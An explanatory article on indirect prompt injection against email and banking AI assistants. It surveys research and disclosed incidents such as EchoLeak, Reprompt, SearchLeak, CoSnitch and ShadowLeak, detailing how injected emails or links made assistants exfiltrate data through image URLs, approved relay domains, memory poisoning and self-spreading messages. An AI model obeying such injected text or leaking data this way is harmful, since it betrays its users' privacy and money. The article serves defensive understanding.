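# Data exfiltration and goal hijacking through injected instructions in email assistants and banking agents

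## How an email or a payment note can give orders to an AI assistant

An AI assistant for email or banking is a language model, a program that continues text, connected to a person's mailbox or bank account. When the person asks in ordinary words for something like a summary of the morning's mail or a list of last month's payments, the assistant fetches the records and answers. Many assistants can also send replies, file documents and pay bills. A language model that can take such actions is an *agent*, and each function it can call, such as searching a mailbox or transferring money, is a *tool*.

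Much of what email and banking assistants read comes from strangers. Anyone who knows a user's email address can send them a message, and anyone who knows their account number can usually send them a few pence with a note attached. If the text contains an instruction, the assistant may carry it out with whatever permissions the user has granted. In this attack, which security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that an assistant will later read on someone else's behalf. Attackers who target email and banking assistants mostly want private data or money.

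### From request to answer

When a user asks an email assistant to "summarise my inbox", the model cannot yet see the inbox. Its *context*, meaning all the text in front of it at that moment, contains only its maker's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe what happens next as a loop. The model's first output is a tool call, which consists of the name of a function (read mail) and the values that the function needs (unread, today). Ordinary software around the model runs the call, gets the messages back and adds their text to the context. Then the model runs again over the whole of it. If the new output contains another tool call, the loop goes round once more. If it contains none, the text goes to the user as the answer. He and colleagues write the context at step *t* as

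*Hₜ* = (*Tᵤ*, *A*₁…*A*ₜ₋₁, *O*₁…*O*ₜ₋₁),

where *Tᵤ* is the user's task, the *A*s are the assistant's actions so far and the *O*s are the results that came back. The next action depends on *Hₜ* and on nothing else. On paper the formula keeps the user's task apart from the returned mail. The model gets them as one string.

When a user asks a banking agent to "show my recent transactions", the tool returns rows with a date, an amount, the name of the other party and a reference. The bank can vouch for the date and the amount, but the payer wrote the reference. In an email, the sender supplies almost everything, including the subject line, body and attachments. Text that someone other than the user or the assistant's maker could have written is *untrusted content*. It enters the assistant's context when the software adds a tool's result. An attacker can get it there without breaking into anything,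 for example by sending an email that the assistant opens when its user asks for a summary.

### Why nothing keeps the instruction out

A clerk who opens a letter demanding the company's files knows not to treat it as an order from the boss. Model makers try to give their models a similar ability. They insert labels that divide the context into the maker's instructions, the user's words, the model's own earlier output, and the results of tools. Training then teaches the model to act on text under the user label and to treat text under the tool label as information. But the labels are in the same stream as everything else, and the model respects them out of learned habit, with no separate mechanism to enforce them.

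Older software had a related problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that it never runs the contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. Detection, training and marking are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks, and in his view it is very possible that none will ever work completely. He would rather class the problem with "confused deputy" flaws, in which an outsider gets a privileged program to use its privileges for the outsider's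 benefit. This description fits a banking agent rather well, since a stranger who isn't allowed to move the money can try to get the agent to move it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied models' internal activity to find out why the labels fail. They wrapped neutral passages from the web in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded a word. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then took text written by users in 200 real conversations and relabelled it as tool output. If the label alone determined the internal activity, the classifier should have identified the text as "tool". In the four models tested, it still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" never more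 than 20 per cent. Text that sounds like a user produces nearly the same internal activity as text labelled "user", and when style and label conflict, style has more effect. Ye and colleagues compare this to guessing a stranger's profession from clothes and manner without checking ID.

An agent is more likely to obey an injected command when the command registers in the model as more like user text. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to give up a secret file while it summarised a web page, keeping the command fixed and varying the wording around it. The success rate rose from 2 per cent when the command registered as least like user text to 70 per cent when it registered as most like it. This is the best explanation now available of why a stranger's sentence in an email can work as an order, but the evidence comes from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the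 researchers leave larger ones to future work.

Injection attacks can fail even when this boundary is missing. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about the problem since 2022, reported a test that the AI company Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in its programming agent, which ran in a mode that screens the agent's actions. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved there but wanted more independent confirmation. The test also used a programming agent, which reads less mail from strangers than an inbox assistant does.

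### How the attack got its names

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, after SQL injection, for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. He distinguishes it from *jailbreaking*, in which users get a model to say something its maker forbids. A successful injection can harm the assistant's user, whereas a successful jailbreak mostly embarrasses the model's maker.

The early experiments were on *direct* injection, where the attacker types the input. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) took 35 sample applications built on GPT-3, such as a grammar corrector, and typed in text meant to override the application's instructions. They used *goal hijacking* to mean making the model print a phrase of the attacker's choosing, and *prompt leaking* to mean making it reveal the application's own instructions. Their best variants succeeded 58.6 and 23.6 per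 cent of the time, respectively, and the most capable model they tried was the easiest to hijack. Those rates describe models long out of date. The term goal hijacking has since broadened to cover any case in which the assistant carries out the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's.

A hijacked grammar corrector is mostly harmless when the attacker is its only user. It becomes a serious problem when the text comes from somewhere other than the user. In mid-February 2023, Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of the German firm sequire technology brought this idea to researchers at the CISPA security institute, and within a week the group had run experiments and written them up (Koltermann, 2023, *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered*). The resulting paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), set out the indirect form of the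 attack, in which the attacker leaves text where the victim's assistant will find it, without using the assistant himself.

Some of their trials used a mock assistant that could search, open pages, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes, using prepared content and no link to real systems. In one trial, an email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, where it could do the same again. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat with instructions in a page open in the browser beside it. The chatbot drew the user into conversation, asked for their real name and offered a link that would have leaked it. These were demonstrations by researchers, with no real victims. The paper predicted much of what followed, including assistants that send out private data because of an email and summaries that misreport what a sender wrote. Germany's Federal Office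 for Information Security took up the issue that year and recommended that a person authorise any potentially critical action before the AI takes it.

Sending a name out through a link is a form of *data exfiltration*, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. An *outbound channel* is any route by which data can leave, such as a sent email, a request to a web address, or an image that loads from an outside server.

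### A user task, an attacker task and some text

A description of any of these attacks has to specify what the user asked for, what the attacker wants and which text the attacker can write. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gave an early definition of this kind, in which the attacker alters the data of the user's task so that the application carries out an injected task instead. *PIArena* (2026) uses the same setup and adds a defender, who has to block the injected task without making the answers to harmless mail worse.

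In the notation of He and colleagues, an attacker with a task *Tₘ* can change only a result, from *Oₜ* to *O′ₜ*, and leaves the user's request, the maker's instructions and the model unchanged. The altered result changes the next context to *H′ₜ₊₁*, from which the model may produce an action that serves *Tₘ*. The attack succeeds if the full sequence of actions meets the attacker's condition, for instance that a certain document reached a certain address.

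*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests AI assistants against injected instructions in simulated applications, including an office mailbox and an online bank. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker tasks, and pairing every user task with every attacker task gives 144 cases. In one case, the user wants the assistant to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to check separately whether the assistant completed the user's task and the attacker's task.

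An agent can follow an injected instruction and still complete the user's task, a case that the word "instead" in the 2023 definition leaves out. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor. A crude injection diverts the report to the attacker, and the supervisor soon asks where it is. A more effective injection makes the agent send the report to both, so the user has no reason to look further, and a test that checks only whether the task was completed will not detect the attack.

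The same pieces also show why no one can recognise an injection from its words alone. In another of Chang and colleagues' examples, a document asks the reader to send the completed report to a given address. That line is content to summarise if the user wanted a summary of the document, but a legitimate order if the user told the agent to follow the document's instructions. Accepting this consequence, He and colleagues leave one kind of case outside what their defence tries to stop. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list and a stranger can edit the list, the stranger can give the agent orders by adding an item, without any injection.

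A user who tells an assistant to "pay this invoice" wants the invoice to determine the amount and the account. A forged invoice with a thief's account number can therefore misdirect the payment without containing any instruction to the assistant, and it could fool a human bookkeeper just as well. The money goes to the thief whether the attack is classed as prompt injection or ordinary invoice fraud.

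### A different tool, or only a different value

Suppose the user asks for a summary of an unpaid invoice, and text inside the invoice causes the assistant to pay it. The assistant has called a tool that the task didn't need. Now suppose the user does ask for the payment, and the injected text changes only the account number. The assistant makes only the tool calls the user wanted, in the expected order, but sends the money to the attacker.

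He and colleagues call the attacker in the invoice summary *control-flow based* and the one who swaps the account number *data-flow based*. Chang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between manipulating the selection of tools and manipulating only content. They also count the assistant's written answer as content, so a summary that reports a $500 invoice as $50 belongs with the changed account number even though no tool malfunctioned. He and colleagues exclude attacks that work through text alone from their defence's scope. Chang and colleagues' broader definition is more useful for email users, because people act on summaries.

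A system can prevent unrequested payments during a summary by turning off the payment tool. This does not prevent an attacker from changing the account number on a payment the user requested, because that task requires the tool. A person or program has to check the number against a source the attacker could not write to.

Some evidence suggests that small changes are also easier to induce. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from legitimate tasks with known good answers and built attacks that keep most of the answer but change one important detail, such as giving 11 a.m. in a workshop announcement for an event that starts at 10. They compared these with the usual kind of test attack, which aims at one fixed outcome whatever the task. They ran each kind of attack three times per task and counted it as successful if any run succeeded. On language tasks such as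 question answering and summarising, attacks that aimed at a slightly wrong answer succeeded more often in all seven models, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. In one model specially trained to resist injection, the usual attacks succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time and the slightly wrong answers 36.7 per cent. The pattern also held for agents using tools.

The attack generator in this study saw the user's request and a correct answer, which a stranger writing to an inbox would not, so the rates do not carry over to real mail. But the comparison suggests that a model can look safe because it rejects instructions that plainly abandon the task, and still accept an altered figure in an otherwise faithful reply. Gong and colleagues rightly say that outside content may supply facts and even guidance for the task, but that instructions in it cannot authorise a departure from what the user asked.

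### What a leak needs and a payment does not

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together leave an AI assistant open to data theft: it has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it has an outbound channel. An inbox nearly supplies all three, since it holds private messages alongside messages from strangers, and sending mail is a natural use of it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, pointed out that all three were present in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed.

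In this invented example, Ines has four new emails: a payslip from her employer, a rent invoice from her landlord, a note from her sister and a message from a stranger. Her assistant can read mail, send mail and make payments. She asks it to summarise the mail and pay the rent. The stranger's message contains an instruction to send him the payslip.

Ines could stop the leak with any one of three changes. She could keep payslips in a folder that the assistant cannot open. The assistant may still follow the instruction, but it would have no payslip to send. She could restrict the assistant to mail from people she knows, so the instruction never enters its context. Or she could take away its sending tool and have the mail program block outside links and images. The assistant might then still copy out the whole payslip, but it would have no way to send it.

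Suppose the stranger wants the rent instead, and his message claims that the landlord has a new account. Hiding the payslip doesn't stop him, because he needs nothing secret from Ines and supplies the account number himself. Blocking outgoing mail and images doesn't stop him either, because the money leaves through the payment tool, which Ines wants to keep. A payment with a free-text reference can also carry data out, since the recipient can read it. Allowing only a preset reference would prevent that, but the rent would still go to the wrong account. Only the restriction to known senders helps, but Chang and colleagues note that an attacker who gets control of a trusted source escapes rules that apply only to untrusted ones. If the stranger has taken over the landlord's mailbox, his message comes from a known sender, and the assistant cannot skip the landlord's mail because the invoice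 is in it.

Products already reflect this split. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ordinary ChatGPT accounts a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says, in a description Willison quotes, that the setting does not keep injected text out of what ChatGPT reads, and that such text could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response". Willison approves of the design because the outbound channel is usually the condition one can remove with the least loss of usefulness. His reasoning holds for Ines's payslip, but limiting outbound requests would not protect her rent.

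A hijack does not require a wrong payment or a broken rule. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller could write only the text attached to its own product, saw none of the user's data and gained no permissions. The seller used this text to instruct the assistant to promote the product and justify it with the user's own preferences, which the assistant was allowed to read. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of cases in which the user chose that product rose by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The users were themselves language models, and the product always met their basic requirements, so it is unknown how far real customers would follow such advice. No private data reached the seller in any of these runs, so a monitor that watched only for leaks would have detected nothing.

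## Leaks through links and images in the assistant's answer

An email assistant can leak private mail even if it has no tool for sending mail, because its written answer can carry the data out. When the model writes a link or image in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, the chat program displays it as a clickable link or a picture. The model also writes the web address, which can contain almost any text after the site's name. Whoever runs the site receives the full address with each request and can log it.

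The stranger who wanted Ines's payslip could therefore get her salary without using her assistant's sending tool. His message would tell the assistant to end its summary with a link to his site, with her salary written into the address. If Ines clicked the link, her browser would request that address, and his server would log it. If the message asked for an image instead, she wouldn't even have to click, because a browser requests an image as soon as it has to display it. The request itself contains the salary, so his server doesn't need to send back an image.

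Researchers call an attack *one-click* if the victim has to click a link, and *zero-click* if the victim doesn't have to do anything beyond ordinary use of the assistant. "Zero-click" is slightly misleading, because the victim usually still has to ask the assistant something that makes it read the attacker's text.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for its office programs, such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Aim named the attack EchoLeak. The flaw behind it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Aim explains how the attack worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

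Anyone whose email reached an employee could have mounted the attack. Only people inside an organisation can use its Copilot, but Copilot prepares its answers by searching the data the employee can open, including emails from outsiders, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It then adds to its context whatever looks relevant, a design called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Aim's email covered several ordinary office subjects, such as onboarding and leave of absence, so that a question about any of them could bring it into the context. The employee did not have to open the email, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

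Once in the context, the email made Copilot pick out the most sensitive item there and write it into a web address. The context included the chat history, any files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. In the attack that Ravia describes, Copilot selected from this data, so an employee who had spent the morning asking it about a planned merger would have had more to lose than one who had asked only about holiday rules. Some accounts make the reach sound wider. Reddy and Gujral (2025), for example, write in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, that the email could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files.

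The attack had to get past four Microsoft safeguards. One was a classifier meant to catch injected instructions in incoming text before they reached the model, but it let Aim's email through. Ravia says this is because good training examples are scarce and injections can vary endlessly in subject, phrasing, tone and language.

A filter on Copilot's answers was meant to catch what the classifier missed. It removed links and images that pointed to outside sites, but failed to recognise some of them. This gave Aim a working one-click attack, since an employee who clicked a remaining link would have sent the data to the attacker.

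To remove the need for a click, Aim tried images, but the browser blocked them. A web page can have a *content security policy*, which includes a list of the sites from which the browser may load images, and Aim's server was not on Microsoft's list. The list did include many of Microsoft's own services, some of which will fetch an outside address on request. Aim first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar service in Teams worked without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then requested an address on Aim's server that contained the data.

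Copilot also cites its sources, so an attentive employee might have noticed a strange email behind an answer about parental leave. The email's instructions got Copilot to leave the email out of its citations. This safeguard was inherently weaker than the others because it relied on the model to cite the text that had hijacked it. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen something like a broken image.

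Aim told Microsoft of the flaw in January. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May, about four months after the report. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June 2025 Microsoft published an advisory that rated the flaw critical, and Aim released the details the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Truesec's *Novel Cyber Attack Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for such flaws.

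According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none either. Microsoft's statement is credible because both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data ran on its own systems, which put it in a good position to check. But the statement still rests on Microsoft's word, since Ravia does not say what the company looked for and the attack was designed to leave the victim with nothing to report.

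### Whether EchoLeak was the first

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported the attack Aim announced as "a world first", and Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Willison described it instead as an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products". In those attacks, injected text makes a model put private data into the address of a link, and clicking the link leaks the data. By the end of 2025 Willison's blog had 41 posts on data theft by prompt injection, and *41 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes leaks through images as one common form. Greshake and colleagues had already shown a leak through a link in Bing Chat in 2023.

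Attacks before EchoLeak had already sent private data out through an assistant's answer. Ravia claims only that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on a widely used AI product that exploited a weakness in the AI itself, relied on no specific user behaviour and put no tight limit on the data taken. Ravia acknowledges earlier attacks that worked when the user pointed a chatbot at a malicious page or file, or that could extract only very restricted data. Willison's post names no earlier case that meets all of these conditions, and the older pattern he describes ends with a click. Ravia's claim may well be true, but adding conditions makes it easier for any attack to count as the first.

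"Real-world" is the more misleading part of the description. EchoLeak was a *proof of concept*, a demonstration by researchers that an attack works, and it targeted a real product but had no real victim. Reddy and Gujral write that before EchoLeak, prompt injection was largely considered theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. They also report that nobody found evidence of criminals using EchoLeak, so it was not a confirmed breach either. They worked from public material and ran no experiments, so their paper is useful as an analysis of Aim's report but does not independently confirm it.

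Aim and Willison also disagree about whether the attack needs a name. Aim called it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside makes a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. Ravia argues that specific names help people build specific defences, and gives the example of the stack overflow, a kind of memory error for which programmers developed a specific protection. Willison replies that the pattern isn't new and doesn't need a term, because models have never been able to take account of where text came from. He is right about the cause, but Ravia's argument has practical merit, because a monitor might be able to catch outside text that makes a model use trusted data even if nobody can build one that recognises injections in general. Aim had built a guardrail around this idea, so it also had a commercial reason to promote the name.

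### Attacks that start with a link

EchoLeak's instruction arrived in an email and took effect when the user later asked the assistant a question. In three later attacks on Microsoft's assistants, all found by the security firm Varonis, the victim's click on a link supplied both the instruction and the question.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. Many AI services accept a question inside a web address, so a link can open the service with the question already entered. In Copilot Personal, the question ran as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could put a request in a link to Microsoft's genuine site and send it to the victim by any means. After one click, Copilot treated the request as though the victim had typed it.

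Unlike an injected email, which changes only a tool's result, one of these links supplies the user's task itself. The software labels the text as the user's words because it arrives through the user's own browser session, so a model that treated everything labelled as tool output as untrusted would still follow it.

In Varonis's test, the request made Copilot insert a piece of the user's data into an address on the researchers' server and open that address. The server replied with another instruction, which Copilot followed, and the exchange continued this way. A security program that inspected only the original link could not have detected the later instructions. Varonis also got past two Copilot safeguards, one meant to stop it from opening an address without a good reason and the other to remove sensitive data from the address first. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted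 a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the data taken included the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack continued after the user closed the chat.

Copilot leaked the data by requesting the address itself, using its ability to read web pages, and not through anything in its answer. A browser's list of approved image sites therefore did not apply. Varonis says the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not affected.

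Varonis published the Reprompt attack in January 2026. Ars Technica covered it on 14 January, and the file name of Varonis's attack diagram contains "202601". Varonis's page is now dated 16 June because the firm revised it that month to mention a later discovery. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026), dated 30 March, is the Cloud Security Alliance's repost of Varonis's text. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis first published.

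Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes a later attack that used the same kind of link against the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. When the victim clicked a link to a Microsoft site, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote the title of an email into the address of an image. The researchers write that they were surprised the technique worked on the business product, given the extra protections that business customers are supposed to have.

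Two further weaknesses allowed the title to leak. Microsoft converted image code in Copilot's answers into harmless text only once an answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image by then. The content security policy should still have blocked a request to an outside server, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature that fetches an image from any address it receives. Teams had served the same purpose in EchoLeak.

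Many services put a login code or a password-reset notice in an email's title, and an attacker who obtains the code in time may be able to take over the account. Varonis says the attack could have reached anything the user could open through Copilot, including message contents, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The request it published extracted an email title, so this list describes what Copilot could search more than what the example extracted. Unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker did not have to wait for sensitive material to turn up in the context, because the link could make Copilot search for it.

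Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published on 18 August, again targeted Copilot Personal. As before, clicking a link started a request that the victim had not written. This time the researchers went after the outside accounts that people connect to Copilot, such as Gmail, Google Drive and calendars. In a test, Copilot read an email in a connected Gmail inbox that contained a password in plain text. It then sent data out by opening an address on the researchers' server, as in Reprompt. The user had already allowed Copilot to read the mail, so whoever wrote the link could make Copilot read it without any malfunction in Gmail or the permission system.

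Varonis researchers found the starting point by asking Copilot why a request in a link could not run automatically, then asking follow-up questions about each reason it gave. While explaining why this was impossible, Copilot described an undocumented setting that did make it possible.

CoSnitch also included a flaw that did not depend on the link. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text in the page could add an instruction to Copilot's permanent memory, the store of notes it carries between conversations. The user would get a normal-looking summary, but the instruction would apply to every later conversation until the user found it in the settings and deleted it. Resetting passwords, as an employer might after a suspected theft, would not remove it.

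Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025 and dates the patches to 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used the attack outside its tests.

### Why SearchLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft gave SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) a CVSS score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own analysis to published flaws, gave it 7.5. The scores differ only because Microsoft and NVD disagree about whether the victim has to do anything for the attack to work.

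Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, marks user interaction as "required". The change log reproduced in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on the tracking site CVEfeed, shows that NVD entered "none" on 8 June. Microsoft and NVD agreed on everything else. The attacker works over a network, needs no account and faces no special difficulty, and the attack exposes a great deal of confidential data without altering or disabling anything.

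For a flaw of this type, version 3.1 of the CVSS formula adds a number for impact to a number for how easily someone can exploit it:

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *U*

The 0.56 represents a high loss of confidentiality. The three fixed factors in the second line are for network access, low complexity and no need for an account. *U* is 0.62 if the victim has to act, as Microsoft judged, and 0.85 if not, as NVD judged. Exploitability is therefore about 2.84 for Microsoft and 3.89 for NVD. The totals are 6.43 and 7.48, which the standard rounds up to 6.5 and 7.5.

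Microsoft's value is right, because nothing happens until the victim clicks the link. NVD made its assessment a week before Varonis published the details, and Microsoft's one-sentence public description of the flaw does not mention a click. NVD's reason for this choice is not on record, but for another Microsoft flaw on which the two differed in the same way, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/10/2026* (2026) gives the reason as "User Interaction not identified". Here too, the analyst probably recorded "none" because the description gave no sign of a click.

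Neither number is of much help in judging how bad the leak would have been for a given company. Microsoft also rated the flaw "critical" on its own scale, although 6.5 counts as medium on the CVSS. Its record lists no known exploitation and no action for customers to take, as Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

### Superhuman and Gemini Enterprise

A lot of this research has focused on Microsoft's assistants, but others have the same weakness. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a nearly textbook attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. The firm placed an email containing an injected instruction in a test inbox and left it unopened. When the user asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail, it retrieved the messages, wrote their contents into the address of an image and included the image in its answer. The browser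 then requested the image.

Superhuman's content security policy blocked requests to unknown sites but allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, a service for online questionnaires. Loading a suitable address on that domain submits an answer to a form. When the browser tried to load an image from such an address, it submitted emails from the inbox to a form that PromptArmor had created and could read. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identifies the permission to load images from this domain as the root cause. A single answer from the assistant leaked the full contents of several sensitive emails in one test, and parts of more than 40 in another. The test inbox held financial, legal and medical messages, so the tests give a fair idea of what a real inbox might lose.

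PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on 8 December, deployed a first repair the next day, and made more repairs on 18 December. PromptArmor reported further findings on 5 January 2026, and Superhuman dealt with those by 11 January, the day before publication. PromptArmor ranks this response among the best it has seen from any company.

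The GeminiJack attack affected Gemini Enterprise, a Google assistant that searches a company's mail, calendars and documents. The security firm Noma discovered it in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The attacker shared a document, sent an email or issued a calendar invitation that contained an instruction. When an employee later ran a routine search, the assistant read the instruction along with the genuine results and sent data out in a request for an image. Emails, calendars and documents could be stolen this way, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Noma called the flaw "an architectural weakness" in how such systems interpret information, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability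 Exposing Corporate Data*. Google has since fixed it.

### Repairing one route at a time

The makers fixed the flaws they were told about. The later problems described in these reports came from closely related routes, not from old ones reopening.

EchoLeak relayed the data through Teams, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025. Ravia's report listed every site from which Copilot's page could load images at the time, including Bing. A year later, SearchLeak sent its data out through Bing. Readers could not have spotted the problem from the list alone, because they also had to know that Bing would fetch an outside address. But Microsoft could have checked whether each site on the list could relay data as Teams had. Varonis now recommends this check to anyone who maintains such a list.

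TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users* described the January 2026 fix for Reprompt as blocking prompt injection through web addresses. But SearchLeak used a web address to inject a prompt into another Copilot product, and CoSnitch did the same in the product Reprompt had targeted. Microsoft already had the CoSnitch report when it fixed Reprompt, but did not ship the CoSnitch patches until August.

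A flaw fixed in one company's product can also remain in another's. PromptArmor publicly described the Google Forms route in Superhuman on 12 January 2026. More than three months later, on 21 April, it reported the same route to OpenAI, whose programming agent Codex had recently gained features for everyday work such as sorting email. *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how a malicious email got Codex to output an image that submitted the complete contents of other emails to the researchers' form, when the user had only asked for help with the inbox. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

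A list of approved sites works poorly against these leaks because it approves addresses by owner, while a leak depends on what the site does with the request. Google and Microsoft are reputable, but they run thousands of functions under a few domain names, and any function that stores or forwards what it receives can leak data through an approved domain. The company that wrote the list may not know when a new function is added.

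Piecemeal repair still has some value. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses at once, and Varonis says that each was necessary, so fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. It also needed a click, which EchoLeak did not. The makers have closed these holes, no theft through them is known, and copying a published attack will no longer work. But the repairs give no reason to think that other routes don't exist, because the injected text still reached the model and the model still followed it. The published cases don't show how many routes remain, since they come from a few firms that look for such flaws and sell protection against them.

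A more thorough fix is to remove the channel. Superhuman did this temporarily by switching off the affected features, which inconvenienced its users. A developer could also block all images from addresses the model has written. That rule would have stopped EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Google Forms attacks, no matter how many approved sites could be exploited. It would not have stopped Reprompt or CoSnitch, in which Copilot opened the address itself. PromptArmor found the same weakness in Superhuman's email assistant, which could search the web and open any address to answer questions. An injected email could therefore make the assistant open an address containing the user's mail, without any image in the answer.

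## Leaks through the assistant's own tools

An agent that can open web pages can leak data by requesting an address that contains it, as Copilot did in Reprompt and CoSnitch. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) treats this as a separate class of attack. If Ines's agent can also post comments or send email, it can write her salary directly in the comment or message instead of putting it in an address.

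An employer's security software has some chance of recording or blocking a leak through an image in the answer, because the victim's own browser requests the image. When an agent leaks data by opening a page, the request comes from wherever the agent runs. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the user may see only a finished answer, and the employer sees only ordinary traffic to and from ChatGPT.

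### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Radware found such a leak in Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that reads sources for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. In an example from Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the user asked it to research the day's emails, especially anything about the process for a new employee. The inbox held a personnel email with an employee's full name and home address, as well as the attacker's email. Deep Research read both, put the name and home address into a URL on the attacker's server, and opened it. It didn't ask the user for confirmation, and the screen showed no sign of the request.

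The attack took only a name and an address, but the agent could read far more of the mailbox. Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (18 September 2025) lists health information, deal data, legal strategy and credentials among the data at risk. Radware expects the attack to work through other accounts that people connect to Deep Research, such as Google Drive, Outlook and Teams, but demonstrated it only on Gmail.

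ChatGPT blocked the researchers' first attempts, and some later ones worked only part of the time. The final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran. An attacker can practice the same way on their own ChatGPT account, so the early refusals would have protected a victim less than they seem to.

Radware argues that a leak from the maker's servers is worse than one through the user's browser because the employer's defences cannot detect it and the destinations are less restricted. ChatGPT would load images only from a limited set of sites, while the researchers found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open. Both points are sound, but OpenAI was better placed than any employer to look for past thefts, because the requests left from its own systems. Radware names no victim, and its timeline records no search by OpenAI for earlier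 misuse. The absence of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that no thefts occurred than it is for EchoLeak, where Microsoft at least said that no customers were affected.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. After the fix, ChatGPT opened web addresses only exactly as it received them and refused to add anything to them.

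On 26 September Radware reported a way past this rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes several attacks on ChatGPT, the simplest of which again began with an email. When the user made any request that involved Gmail, ChatGPT read the message and sent private data out through OpenAI's servers. In another version, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which mailed the same malicious message to each one. This attack could therefore spread even if ChatGPT had no permission to send email, whereas the mock assistant that Greshake and colleagues tested in 2023 forwarded such a message itself.

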